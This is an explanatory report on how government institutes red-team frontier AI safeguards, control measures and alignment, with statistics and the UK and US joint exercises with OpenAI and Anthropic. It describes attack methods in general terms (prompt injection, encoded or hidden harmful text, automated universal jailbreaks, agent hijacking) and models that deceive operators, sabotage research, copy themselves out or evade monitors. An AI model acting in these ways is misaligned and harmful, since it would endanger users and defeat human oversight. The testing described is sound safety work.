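# Government red teaming of frontier AI: how states test misuse safeguards, control measures and alignment

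## What government red teams test, and who runs them

In government red teaming of frontier AI, state testers attack the protections around the most capable AI models, with the developers' agreement, so that the developers can fix the weaknesses. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and the centre's team later attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security flaws, combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI says it used such findings to fix the flaws.

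Red teaming means testing a protection by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's consent. The term comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Consent keeps the work legal. It also allows the owner to explain how the protection works, give testers access to versions of the model that no customer sees, and fix flaws before anyone publishes them. Government teams test misuse safeguards, control measures and alignment techniques this way. The three kinds of test differ mainly in who the attacker is supposed to be.

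### Three targets

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. The adversary is a human user who wants, for example, instructions for a weapon, and who will lie, rephrase and keep trying to get them. The safeguard fails if the user gets the help. A universal jailbreak, meaning one reusable attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of prohibited requests, is a much worse failure than a trick that extracts one answer once, because whoever finds it can give it to people with no skill of their own.

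The ChatGPT Agent exercise is a borderline case in this category because the imagined attacker was an outsider trying to turn a user's own agent against that user. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assigned both problems to a single team in its March 2025 research plans, *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*.

A control measure is meant to prevent harm by an AI agent even if the agent is working against its operators. For instance, a company might have a second model read everything a coding agent does and pass suspicious steps to a human auditor. Misuse safeguards are little help here because, as AISI pointed out, they weren't designed to resist deliberate subversion by the model itself. Testers can't simply order a treacherous model to try the measure, so they use a stand-in, a model set up to attempt something harmful in a realistic copy of a workplace.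 The measure fails if it neither catches nor blocks the harmful act. The value of such a test depends on how realistic the stand-in and the workplace are, and AISI listed both among its unsolved problems.

An alignment technique is a training method meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend. Here too the model is the adversary, but testers study the actual model instead of playing its part themselves. They put it in situations where it could deceive its operators, sabotage research or copy itself out of their reach, and watch what it does. The technique fails if the model acts against its operators' intentions when it has the chance. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

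A control test checks whether the restrictions on a model would hold if the model tried to get around them, while an alignment test checks whether it would try. UK AISI wanted work on both because it believed in 2025 that control methods do not scale reliably past the level of capability at which human auditors can no longer cope.

### One request through the layers

Misuse safeguards come in layers, which are easiest to understand by following a single request. Suppose somebody asks a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's servers, how to make a nerve agent.

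The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model itself to turn down requests of this kind. The model then refuses a plainly worded request, but a user can disguise the request's purpose, and training on many blunt requests may not have prepared the model for that disguise.

Around the model sit classifiers. A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks or flags those it judges dangerous. The input classifier usually reads the user's message before the main model has written a word. It has no conversation to keep up and nobody to please; it only has to sort. If the disguised question gets past it, and past the refusal training too, the model starts to answer, and an output classifier reads the answer. Dressing up the question helps the user less at this stage, because the classifier is looking at what the model actually wrote. (Set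 the classifiers too strictly, of course, and they start blocking chemistry teachers.)

Account monitoring is slower but covers more of a user's activity. Messages that seem harmless individually can still form a pattern over a week, such as a string of blocked requests on one subject. The developer can then ban the account or take a milder step. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A ban stops further questions from that account, but the user keeps any answers already received, and a determined person may well open another account.

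UK AISI classes refusal training as a model-level safeguard and real-time monitors, such as the classifiers, as system-level ones. It adds two groups that the person asking about nerve agents would never notice. Access safeguards give vetted users or organisations a more advanced or less restricted system than the public gets. Maintenance safeguards, such as quickly repairing newly discovered holes, make use of a red team's findings. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that the old holes are still closed.

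Layers of safeguards make a model harder to attack and also harder to test. An attack on the public product has to get through every layer, so a team that has beaten only the refusal training has not shown that a customer could get a harmful answer. Testers need every layer switched on to find out whether the full set stops an attack, and they need the developer to switch some layers off to find out which ones are stopping it.

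Most of these safeguards stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't ban their account and they can choose whether to install a classifier. Only the innermost layer is left, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing. One way to strengthen that layer is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI's *Blog* summarises an October 2026 test of this idea on protein models. The filtering worked, but the test could not rule out that further training would undo it.

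### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off. It is easy to confuse with safeguard testing because the same institutes do both on the same models, and the terms overlap. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 review by the British institute's director and chief technology officer (Ilott and Leung), uses "red-teaming" for sessions in which threat experts question a model in depth to assess its risks, which can also be a capability evaluation.

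On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had completed Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps to resemble the network of a firm doing sensitive commercial research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. It has no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

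The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as they are in public deployment. The 23 successes are evidence of the models' skill, but not of how well the refusals and classifiers work, since neither was tested.

Even as a measure of skill, the result needs some care, because the range had automated protection but no security staff watching it, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside the network than the institute had intended. The institute also did not measure uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with a model than with other tools. Measuring uplift takes a different design, similar to a clinical trial, in which novices or students attempt a task with and without the model.

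Developers give testers helpful-only models, versions with the refusal training removed, because refusals can hide skills that a jailbreak would expose. These models also show what an attacker would gain if an attack worked perfectly. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from NIST, which houses the American centre, confirms that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, not all of them attacks on safeguards.

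A capability evaluation can establish how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Finding out whether the safeguards are good enough for such a model requires a separate test, in which someone attacks them.

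The two sorts of evidence also support different arguments in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In November 2024 UK AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which try to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. In May 2025 it published an example safety case based on safeguards against misuse. After Zero Energy, it is hard to see how anyone could make an inability argument for the Astra models. A safeguards argument is still possible, but it needs evidence that the safeguards hold, which makes attempts to break them much more important.

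### The bodies that do the testing

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first body of its kind, and changed "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the time that its focus had been on security from the start. The institute does work on AI that escapes human control, although Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that it no longer appeared to be focusing on this risk and would stop watching societal risks. Within a month of the name change, it was recruiting for teams on control and alignment, and both subjects are now part of its Red Team's work. Its remit no longer includes bias, as the government had said would happen.

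The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Until July 2026 it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham then broke up. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute among the responsibilities moving to the centre of government. Older descriptions, including UK AISI's *About* page, still give the former department. The institute tests models before and after release, advises officials and funds research. Ilott and Leung wrote that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. In late November 2026, Burnham offered its services more widely, to companies that want independent evaluation and to other governments, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

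AISI's Red Team has three sub-teams, according to its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*. The Misuse sub-team attacks safeguards, looks for new kinds of attack and builds tools that automate the search. The Control sub-team works with AI companies on the measures they use to contain their own agents, and writes algorithms to find failures in those measures. The Alignment sub-team looks for deception, research sabotage and attempts by models to copy themselves elsewhere, and tries to find the causes of this behaviour. All three report to the companies and to British officials, and the team shares findings with allied governments. Zero Energy appeared separately, under the institute's work on cyber and autonomous systems.

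The American centre has had three names. It began in 2024, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency (FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025)). In autumn 2026 it became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows an executive order by President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence" across the government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects at the space agency.

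CAISI's remit is narrower than the British one. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a stated focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. Its remit does not mention control measures or the alignment of American models, so most published government work on those two targets is British.

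The European Union's AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, is a regulator. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which require developers of the most powerful models to do their own adversarial testing. The Act also lets the Office evaluate models itself. Other countries, including Canada and Australia, have institutes too. Since November 2024, these bodies have met in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, most recently in Seoul in July 2026.

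## What a red-team result can prove

A red team that breaks a safeguard proves that it can fail, but a red team that gives up proves much less, because the next team may know a trick that the first one didn't. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes this asymmetry in computer security generally, where observation can show that a system is insecure but not that an arbitrary system is secure. Officials can therefore ask how much work it takes to break a model's safeguards, and whether the people they are worried about would do that much work, but it would be pointless to ask a red team whether the safeguards are unbreakable. In 2025, UK AISI helped write two papers on methods for answering such questions from attack results.

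### The five steps of the Principles

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, gives developers a five-step process for testing misuse safeguards.

The developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. Company policies are usually rules for users, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks. The developer turns this rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks. Preferably, it also names the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making. Stopping an unskilled teenager and stopping a foreign intelligence service are very different requirements, and a red team that doesn't know which one applies can't tell whether its attack counts as a safeguard failure.

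Attack success rates are just as hard to interpret without a stated requirement. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers can compare these rates only if they first specify which harmful requests they care about, what counts as success and what the attacker may do. If an attack works on 2% of tries at each request, and testers allow 100 independent tries per request and count any success, it works on about 87% of requests.

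In the second step, the developer describes the safeguards it plans to use. The Principles cover system, access and maintenance safeguards, but not protection against theft of the model. The developer needn't share commercially sensitive details with everyone. Customers can reach the same model through platforms with different safeguards, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major way of offering the model.

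Evidence comes third, and red teaming is one kind. A red team can attack all the safeguards together or one component at a time. The developer can also test the safeguards against a fixed set of prompts, or use AI to automate the search for attacks. AISI wants outsiders either to gather some of this evidence or to assess the developer's. According to GovAI, current evaluations largely test safeguards at the level of the model and leave out parts such as access controls and monitoring after release.

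The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment, since people will keep inventing jailbreaks after release. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. AISI would like third parties to criticise that justification and the public to see a version of it, redacted if necessary.

The last step is the hardest to carry out because somebody has to decide how much resistance is enough, such as whether a safeguard that holds for 40 hours of expert attack is good enough for a model that could help with a biological weapon. AISI took up the problem three months later in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which treats it as a matter of choosing metrics and setting thresholds on them for a given level of risk. No standard answer has emerged, but there is a worked proposal.

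### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer whose model could give real help with some large-scale harm. Because the developer cannot argue that the model is unable to help, it has to show that, with the safeguards in place, the model adds less than some chosen amount of expected harm. The attackers in the example are novices with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend.

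Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a malicious user would need to know. Red-team members then try to get the safeguarded model to answer the requests, in any wording and any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the helpful-only model's answer). Each member's results form a curve that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer combines these curves and extrapolates from them.

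An uplift model turns the combined curve into risk. For any given situation, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of the time that novices are willing to put in, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who puts in time t. Threat experts estimate the first three. They also estimate p(t) for a world without the AI model, and use capability evaluations to estimate it for a world in which the model is available with no safeguards. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model.

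The red team's result enters through p(t) for the protected model. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice makes Q requests per day, so that r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. Getting those requests past the safeguards takes an additional time E(r), which is what the red team has measured. The novice then has the same chance of success as before, only later:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

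Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice needs answers to 100 requests, makes five a day, and has a one in ten chance of success after getting them all (and none before). Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. The red team finds that getting 100 requests past the safeguards adds 40 days, for a total of 60. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 would persist for 60, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 5% to 0.5%. With 20 attempts a year, successes fall from one a year to one every ten years. If novices with no AI model would succeed once every 50 years, the protected model adds 0.08 successes a year. The developer multiplies that by the damage per success and compares the product with its threshold.

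The safeguards in this example reduce risk because people give up, though the attack remains possible for everyone. Experts, not the red team, estimated how soon people give up. If one novice in five would persist for 60 days, the risk from the protected model would be four times as high, with the same red-team result.

### The assumptions that matter most

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If access to the AI model also led more people to try, or made a successful attack more damaging, a or D would increase, but the formula holds both fixed. Another assumption is that novices facing safeguards make the same requests in the same order as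 they would without them. They might instead drop the requests that the safeguards block most reliably and look those answers up elsewhere.

They also assume a fixed number of independent attempts per year. They assume that an attempt must last at least two weeks to have any chance of success, and that novices gain nothing from more than a fixed number of answers per day. These assumptions are better suited to a slow project, such as making a pathogen, than to a cyberattack that takes an afternoon.

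Besides the uplift model, the safety case needs separate evidence for each of the smaller claims that support its main one: that the requests given to the red team are representative, that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in deployment, and that the model behaves in the test as it will after release. Evaluation awareness threatens the last claim, but Clymer and colleagues consider the threat minor in their example, partly because they think a misaligned model is unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices.

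Because safeguards can fail after release, the developer in the example keeps testing and promises to correct the deployment within a month of seeing risk rise towards the threshold. To check whether a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse in which somebody releases a universal jailbreak that makes the protected model as useful to attackers as the unprotected one. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices who had just begun still needed time to finish. That leaves two months to spare, under the seemingly optimistic assumption that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers. Clymer and colleagues leave the problem open for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

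They call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", so its output shouldn't be treated as a measurement. The model is useful because it makes the guesses explicit and open to dispute. Someone who thinks novices are more persistent than assumed can change f(t) and see whether the conclusion still holds. Readers can't do this when they are told only that a red team found the safeguards "robust".

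### What a ban is worth

This safety case tests account bans separately. If the developer kept banning the red team's accounts during the main test, the team would have less time to look for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. So the system tells team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team finds out how hard it is to get a new account past the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

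Even a small chance of a ban per flagged query can stop an attacker who needs many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each flagged query carries an independent 2% chance of a ban. An account then has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of surviving 20 flags and about a 2% chance (0.98^200) of surviving 200. A user who is flagged a few times will probably keep the account, whereas someone who needs 200 flagged attempts to perfect a jailbreak will almost certainly lose it. A red team whose accounts are exempt from bans will miss this obstacle unless it counts its flags.

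The 2% is the chance that a single account lasts through all 200 flags, but attackers may have more than one account. On average, 200 flags lead to only four bans. An attacker who can open eight accounts, moving to the next after each ban, will get through all 200 about 95% of the time. The protection then depends on how much time and money each new account takes, which is why the second team attacks the identity checks.

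Attackers can also divide the work or share a finished jailbreak. If ten people each trigger 20 of the flags, each has a 67% chance of keeping their account, and they can pool what they learn. Or one person can use several accounts to develop a jailbreak and then post it online. A novice who copies it doesn't have to trigger the 200 flags it took to develop, and one who triggers only five keeps the account about 90% of the time. The developer's best defense is to respond quickly. The developer in the safety case updates its models every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks, so a copied attack may not work for long.

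Even on one account, the flags may not be independent. If half of all attackers use a style that carries a 4% chance of a ban per flag, and the other half use one that reviewers always mistake for chemistry homework, the average chance at the start is still 2% per flag. But after 200 flags, nearly everyone in the first group has been banned and no one in the second has, so the overall survival rate is 50% instead of the 2% calculated by assuming independence. That calculation can also overestimate survival, because a company that treats repeated flags as increasingly suspicious will ban people sooner.

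### When the attack fails

If testers draw 100 attack prompts at random from a large pool and none of them works, they can say with 95% confidence that the success rate across the pool is below about 3%. This is because, if 3% of the pool worked, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. More generally, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n after n independent trials without a success, as long as n is reasonably large.

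A clean result is weak evidence against rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model that sometimes fails would still get a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the result would be clean 59% of the time, and at one in 10,000 it would be clean 95% of the time. Lowering that 95% to 5% would take about 30,000 prompts. The prompts would also have to be independent, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. In one of Kaur's examples, with families of 25 similar prompts and a modest correlation within each family, the test provides about as much information as one with 29% as many independent prompts. By that rough guide, the upper bound on the failure rate after 100 clean trials rises from 3% to about 10%.

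Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, does not dismiss such tests. For failures that would turn up in about one prompt in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts is good evidence of safety, and it should shift an observer's beliefs more than a single failure would. The difficulty is with rare and catastrophic failures, which government testers care about most.

All of this applies to random trials, but an attacker searches deliberately for a prompt that works. The 3% bound covers only prompts from the pool the testers sampled. An attacker can try a prompt from outside that pool, study why it nearly worked, and change it. If one wording in a million gets through, random sampling will almost never find it, but a person who gets useful hints from each refusal might find it in a week. They can then use the same wording every time, which raises their success rate well above one in a million.

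For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI collected more than 60 common types of jailbreak and built tools to combine them automatically. Numerous universal jailbreaks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, which proves that both models have a weakness. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, so an attacker will need something better than this collection of known methods to get past them. This is useful to know because many would-be attackers have nothing better, but the test doesn't estimate how long a skilled person would take to invent a new method.

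Human red teams do search, so their failures are more relevant to a determined adversary, but they produce far fewer failures than the number of prompts suggests. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run only one trial. For a second trial, somebody else has to start from the beginning. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reported in October 2024 that expert red teaming usually tests each scenario only once because it takes so much human effort.

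How much one failed campaign should reassure anyone depends on how much more often the team fails against strong safeguards than against weak ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a strong safeguard as against a weak one (90% versus 10%). If it breaks 85% of the strong ones, it is only one and a half times as likely to fail against a strong safeguard (15% versus 10%), so its failure is much weaker evidence that the safeguard is strong. The team's success rate against weak safeguards is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to judge what a failure means.

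Testers can measure part of this with a positive control, a system they already know is weak. If the team can't break that system either, its failure to break the real target is little evidence that the target is secure. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed against those models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when a red team had little access or few resources. In 2024, AISI considered the science too young for outside testers to certify a system as safe.

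### Whose effort?

Measuring security by the effort needed to defeat it is an old idea, and so is the objection that the result depends on the attacker as well as the system. At a 1996 conference on computer assurance, two researchers from Chalmers University in Sweden described how they had asked students to break into a computer system. The time to a breach averaged about four hours, according to the *Conference Report*. Professional hackers might have needed only 20 minutes to break into the same system.

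Red-team estimates for AI have the same problem, along with some new ones. The scoring rule can change the estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a set of classifiers against universal jailbreaks. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards, and the attackers reported their own development time. A stricter pass mark would have made the same safeguards look harder to beat. The estimate also depends on whether red teamers know the correct answer in advance. Clymer and colleagues note that this makes their job easier, because they can tell where the model's answer is wrong.

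Even if a red team was mediocre, its effort estimate still sets an upper bound on the effort needed to break a safeguard. If the team breaks it in ten hours, then ten hours is enough for people with that team's skill, tools and access. A better team might do it in five. If ten hours is already too few, the developer knows that it has to strengthen the safeguard.

This reply works only for showing that a model is unsafe. To argue that a model is safe, a developer needs a lower bound on the hours novices will need. Clymer and colleagues get one by claiming that members of the red team are on average more competent than individual novices. If that is true, the team's time understates the time a novice would need, so the estimate errs on the safe side. They try to make it true by hiring people with a record of beating safeguards, paying them bonuses for success and dropping those who do much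 worse than their colleagues. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer. The team also gets everything a novice could get, including a cash budget, other AI models and whatever is for sale on black markets.

That comparison is between one red teamer and one novice working alone. But after release, everybody can attack the safeguards at once, and the novice can copy a shared jailbreak. To address this, Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep searching the internet for new jailbreaks throughout the deployment. Their hypothetical developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and if the black-market price of a jailbreak falls to what a novice might conceivably pay, the developer buys it first.

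## Joint exercises against developers' misuse safeguards

Clymer and colleagues' safety case describes a hypothetical developer. In real exercises, government testers attack a company's safeguards, the company fixes the flaws they find, and the testers attack again, usually without anyone publishing an estimate of the remaining risk. The fullest public accounts date from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI described its work with the British and American institutes and Anthropic did the same in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

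The institutes published very little about these exercises. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirm that the work took place and refer readers to the companies' websites. The companies therefore chose which flaws the public would hear about. They had good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker, but they also left out harmless information about how many government testers took part and how many hours they worked.

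The two companies' accounts and OpenAI's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) contain enough detail to reconstruct the usual order of steps in an exercise, though neither company describes a single exercise from beginning to end.

### Agreeing on what counts as a break

An exercise needs a list of requests that the safeguards are supposed to stop. According to OpenAI's July 2025 system card, *ChatGPT agent*, the company gave government testers specific questions about biological risks, which they used to attack the agent's safeguards.

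OpenAI's policy on biology has three main categories. The model must refuse all help with making biological weapons. It must not give detailed, practical help with high-risk "dual-use" work, such as modifying a virus, even though a vaccine researcher might need that help. It may give general scientific explanations, so a tester who gets ChatGPT Agent to explain what a virus is has not bypassed a safeguard.

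With a list from the developer, the two sides are less likely to argue afterwards about whether an answer should have been blocked. But the exercise then tests only how well the safeguards enforce the policy. If the policy allows something dangerous, users can get it without an attack. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with its own red team of biosafety experts, who submitted 179 sets of conversations. Sixteen exceeded the company's threshold for biological risk. For each, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many fell into each group.

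Government testers can question a developer's policy as well as its safeguards, since they know things about weapons and espionage that a software company may not. Anthropic says both institutes challenged its assumptions about threats and pointed out where it might need more evidence.

Cybersecurity policies are harder to write because a criminal may ask for the same help as a penetration tester, a professional who breaks into a client's network with permission. Anthropic decided to block help with penetration testing in Claude Fable 5, its June 2026 model, until it had better ways to limit that help to people it could trust. A red team that gets this help from Fable 5 has beaten the safeguard but may not have obtained anything dangerous.

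### What the testers receive

Both companies gave government testers far more than a customer gets.

| | Anthropic, to both institutes | OpenAI, to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Several early versions of its classifiers, then newer ones as it improved them | Unreleased prototypes |
| Models | A range from completely unprotected to fully protected, including helpful-only models | Helpful-only models, and custom set-ups with some protections switched off |
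| Policy | Specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers | Internal guidance on biological misuse |
| Design | Documents on the safeguards' architecture, known weaknesses and internal safeguards reports | Details of the safeguards' design |
| Live information | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of its safety monitors |
| Account bans | Not stated | Switched off |

The live information can save testers a lot of time. A member of the public who sends a disguised request learns only whether the system blocked it, but a tester who can see the classifier's score also learns how close the request came to getting through and whether the next version does better. OpenAI's monitor is a classifier that writes out its reasoning before it decides, so AISI's testers could read why it had let something through.

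The range of models lets testers start with an easy target. Anthropic describes testers developing attacks against the base model, then refining those attacks to get past increasingly strong protections. Testers can judge the jailbroken answers by comparing them with the helpful-only model's answers.

OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of this help, and says that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for them to find. This argument is weaker for design documents than for live scores or immunity from bans. Security engineers have long assumed that an enemy will eventually learn how a system works, and a design document only has to leak once. To get live scores or immunity from bans, an attacker would need continuing access to the company's systems. A flaw that testers found by reading about the design is therefore a more realistic threat than one they found through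 thousands of scored attempts from an account that couldn't be banned. The companies rarely say which kind of help led to which flaw.

### Attacking the parts, then the whole

Besides refusal training, ChatGPT Agent had two classifiers to guard against biological misuse. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology and passed them to a slower reasoning monitor, which determined whether the user could see the answer.

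OpenAI tested each layer separately. The trained model responded safely to 88% of a set of difficult prompts from biosafety experts. The fast classifier recognised 96% of biology-related content, and the reasoning monitor recognised 84% of the dangerous content in a set of hard cases. If these figures applied to the same prompts and the layers failed independently, about 2% of the experts' prompts would get a dangerous answer past everything:

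0.12 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.84) ≈ 0.02

This is too optimistic for a determined attacker, who looks for wording that works against all the layers at once. OpenAI switched off selected protections so that AISI could attack single layers, and AISI also attacked the whole product.

The end-to-end tests revealed a kind of flaw that testing the parts separately would have missed. In some configurations of the product, harmful content could go in or come out without triggering moderation, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped.

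Anthropic's exercise centred on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to spot and stop jailbreaks. Both institutes tested successive versions, including with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release in 2025, and kept testing after deployment. Some of the weaknesses they found involved prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an AI system mistakes for genuine instructions or information. Others involved encoding the harmful text, or hiding it among harmless material, so that the classifiers didn't detect it. The testers also built software that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

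Anthropic patched the prompt-injection flaws and improved its detection of encoded text. It says its classifiers can now recognise such text regardless of the encoding, but tests can't fully confirm this because attackers can always invent new encodings.

One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's standard detection missed, and the company decided to restructure the safeguard instead of patching it. A patch would have stopped that jailbreak, but an attacker could have looked for another that exploited the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't describe the new design or say how well similar attacks work against it. The decision is still good evidence that the testers found an important flaw, because companies don't usually rebuild a security system to fix a minor one.

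### Reports, repairs and retests

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The early rounds used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds of attack and repair, the testers found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. Starting early therefore exposed weaknesses in the new product before it was ready.

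By the end of the summer, OpenAI had received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led it to change the product, and others to correct how it enforced its policies or retrain its classifiers. It also tested its monitors on AISI's universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI has a remediation team for flaws found after launch. The team may check that it can reproduce the attack, confirm that the monitors missed it, patch the monitors, and consider whether the model needs more training. Reproducing an attack can take some effort because a model may give different answers to the same prompt.

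After a developer repairs a safeguard, testers need to attack it again. A classifier trained on ten examples of a jailbreak may recognise only those ten, so testers have to try variations as well as the original. Anthropic says this kind of sustained work helps outside teams find more complex flaws than a single evaluation would, and it kept in daily contact with the institutes at critical times.

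OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a rare measurement of a repair's effect, though the attack, a jailbreak, came from the company's own automated red teaming. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 83.0% when OpenAI added the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly made the model less capable. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10%, and after repairs it was zero. That zero applies only to this attack, and the safeguards' overall failure rate would have to include attacks that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

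The public record also doesn't show how many jailbreaks there were in ChatGPT Agent beyond the seven that OpenAI repaired. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system card reports that red-teamers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, but outsiders still don't know how hard it is to find another.

Two teams can roughly estimate the total number of flaws by working separately and comparing their results. Suppose each team finds ten flaws and five of them are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. If the teams have only one flaw in common, the estimate is 100. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The estimate is too low when some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones, but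 it would still be more informative than a list of repairs. Anthropic may well have the data to try this, since two governments tested the same classifiers, but it credits its list of flaws to the testers of both institutes together.

UK AISI judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger over the course of the work. Towards the end, developing a universal jailbreak that beat the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. AISI's testers were exempt from bans, but an ordinary user would probably have lost the account. The change in how hard the same team had to work is better evidence of improvement than the number of repairs. The team was also getting to know the system, so the safeguards may have improved more than the change in effort suggests.

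OpenAI tested its enforcement separately, with other red-teamers. It ran two days of their traffic through its normal review process, and every active red-teamer was queued for human review and lost their account. The result is reassuring, but red-teamers who spend all day trying to get a chatbot to discuss bioweapons are presumably easier to spot than someone who tries a few times a week.

### The hijacking of ChatGPT Agent

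The American centre's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 was closer to conventional hacking. Early access helped its team learn how the system was built, and the team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for flaws.

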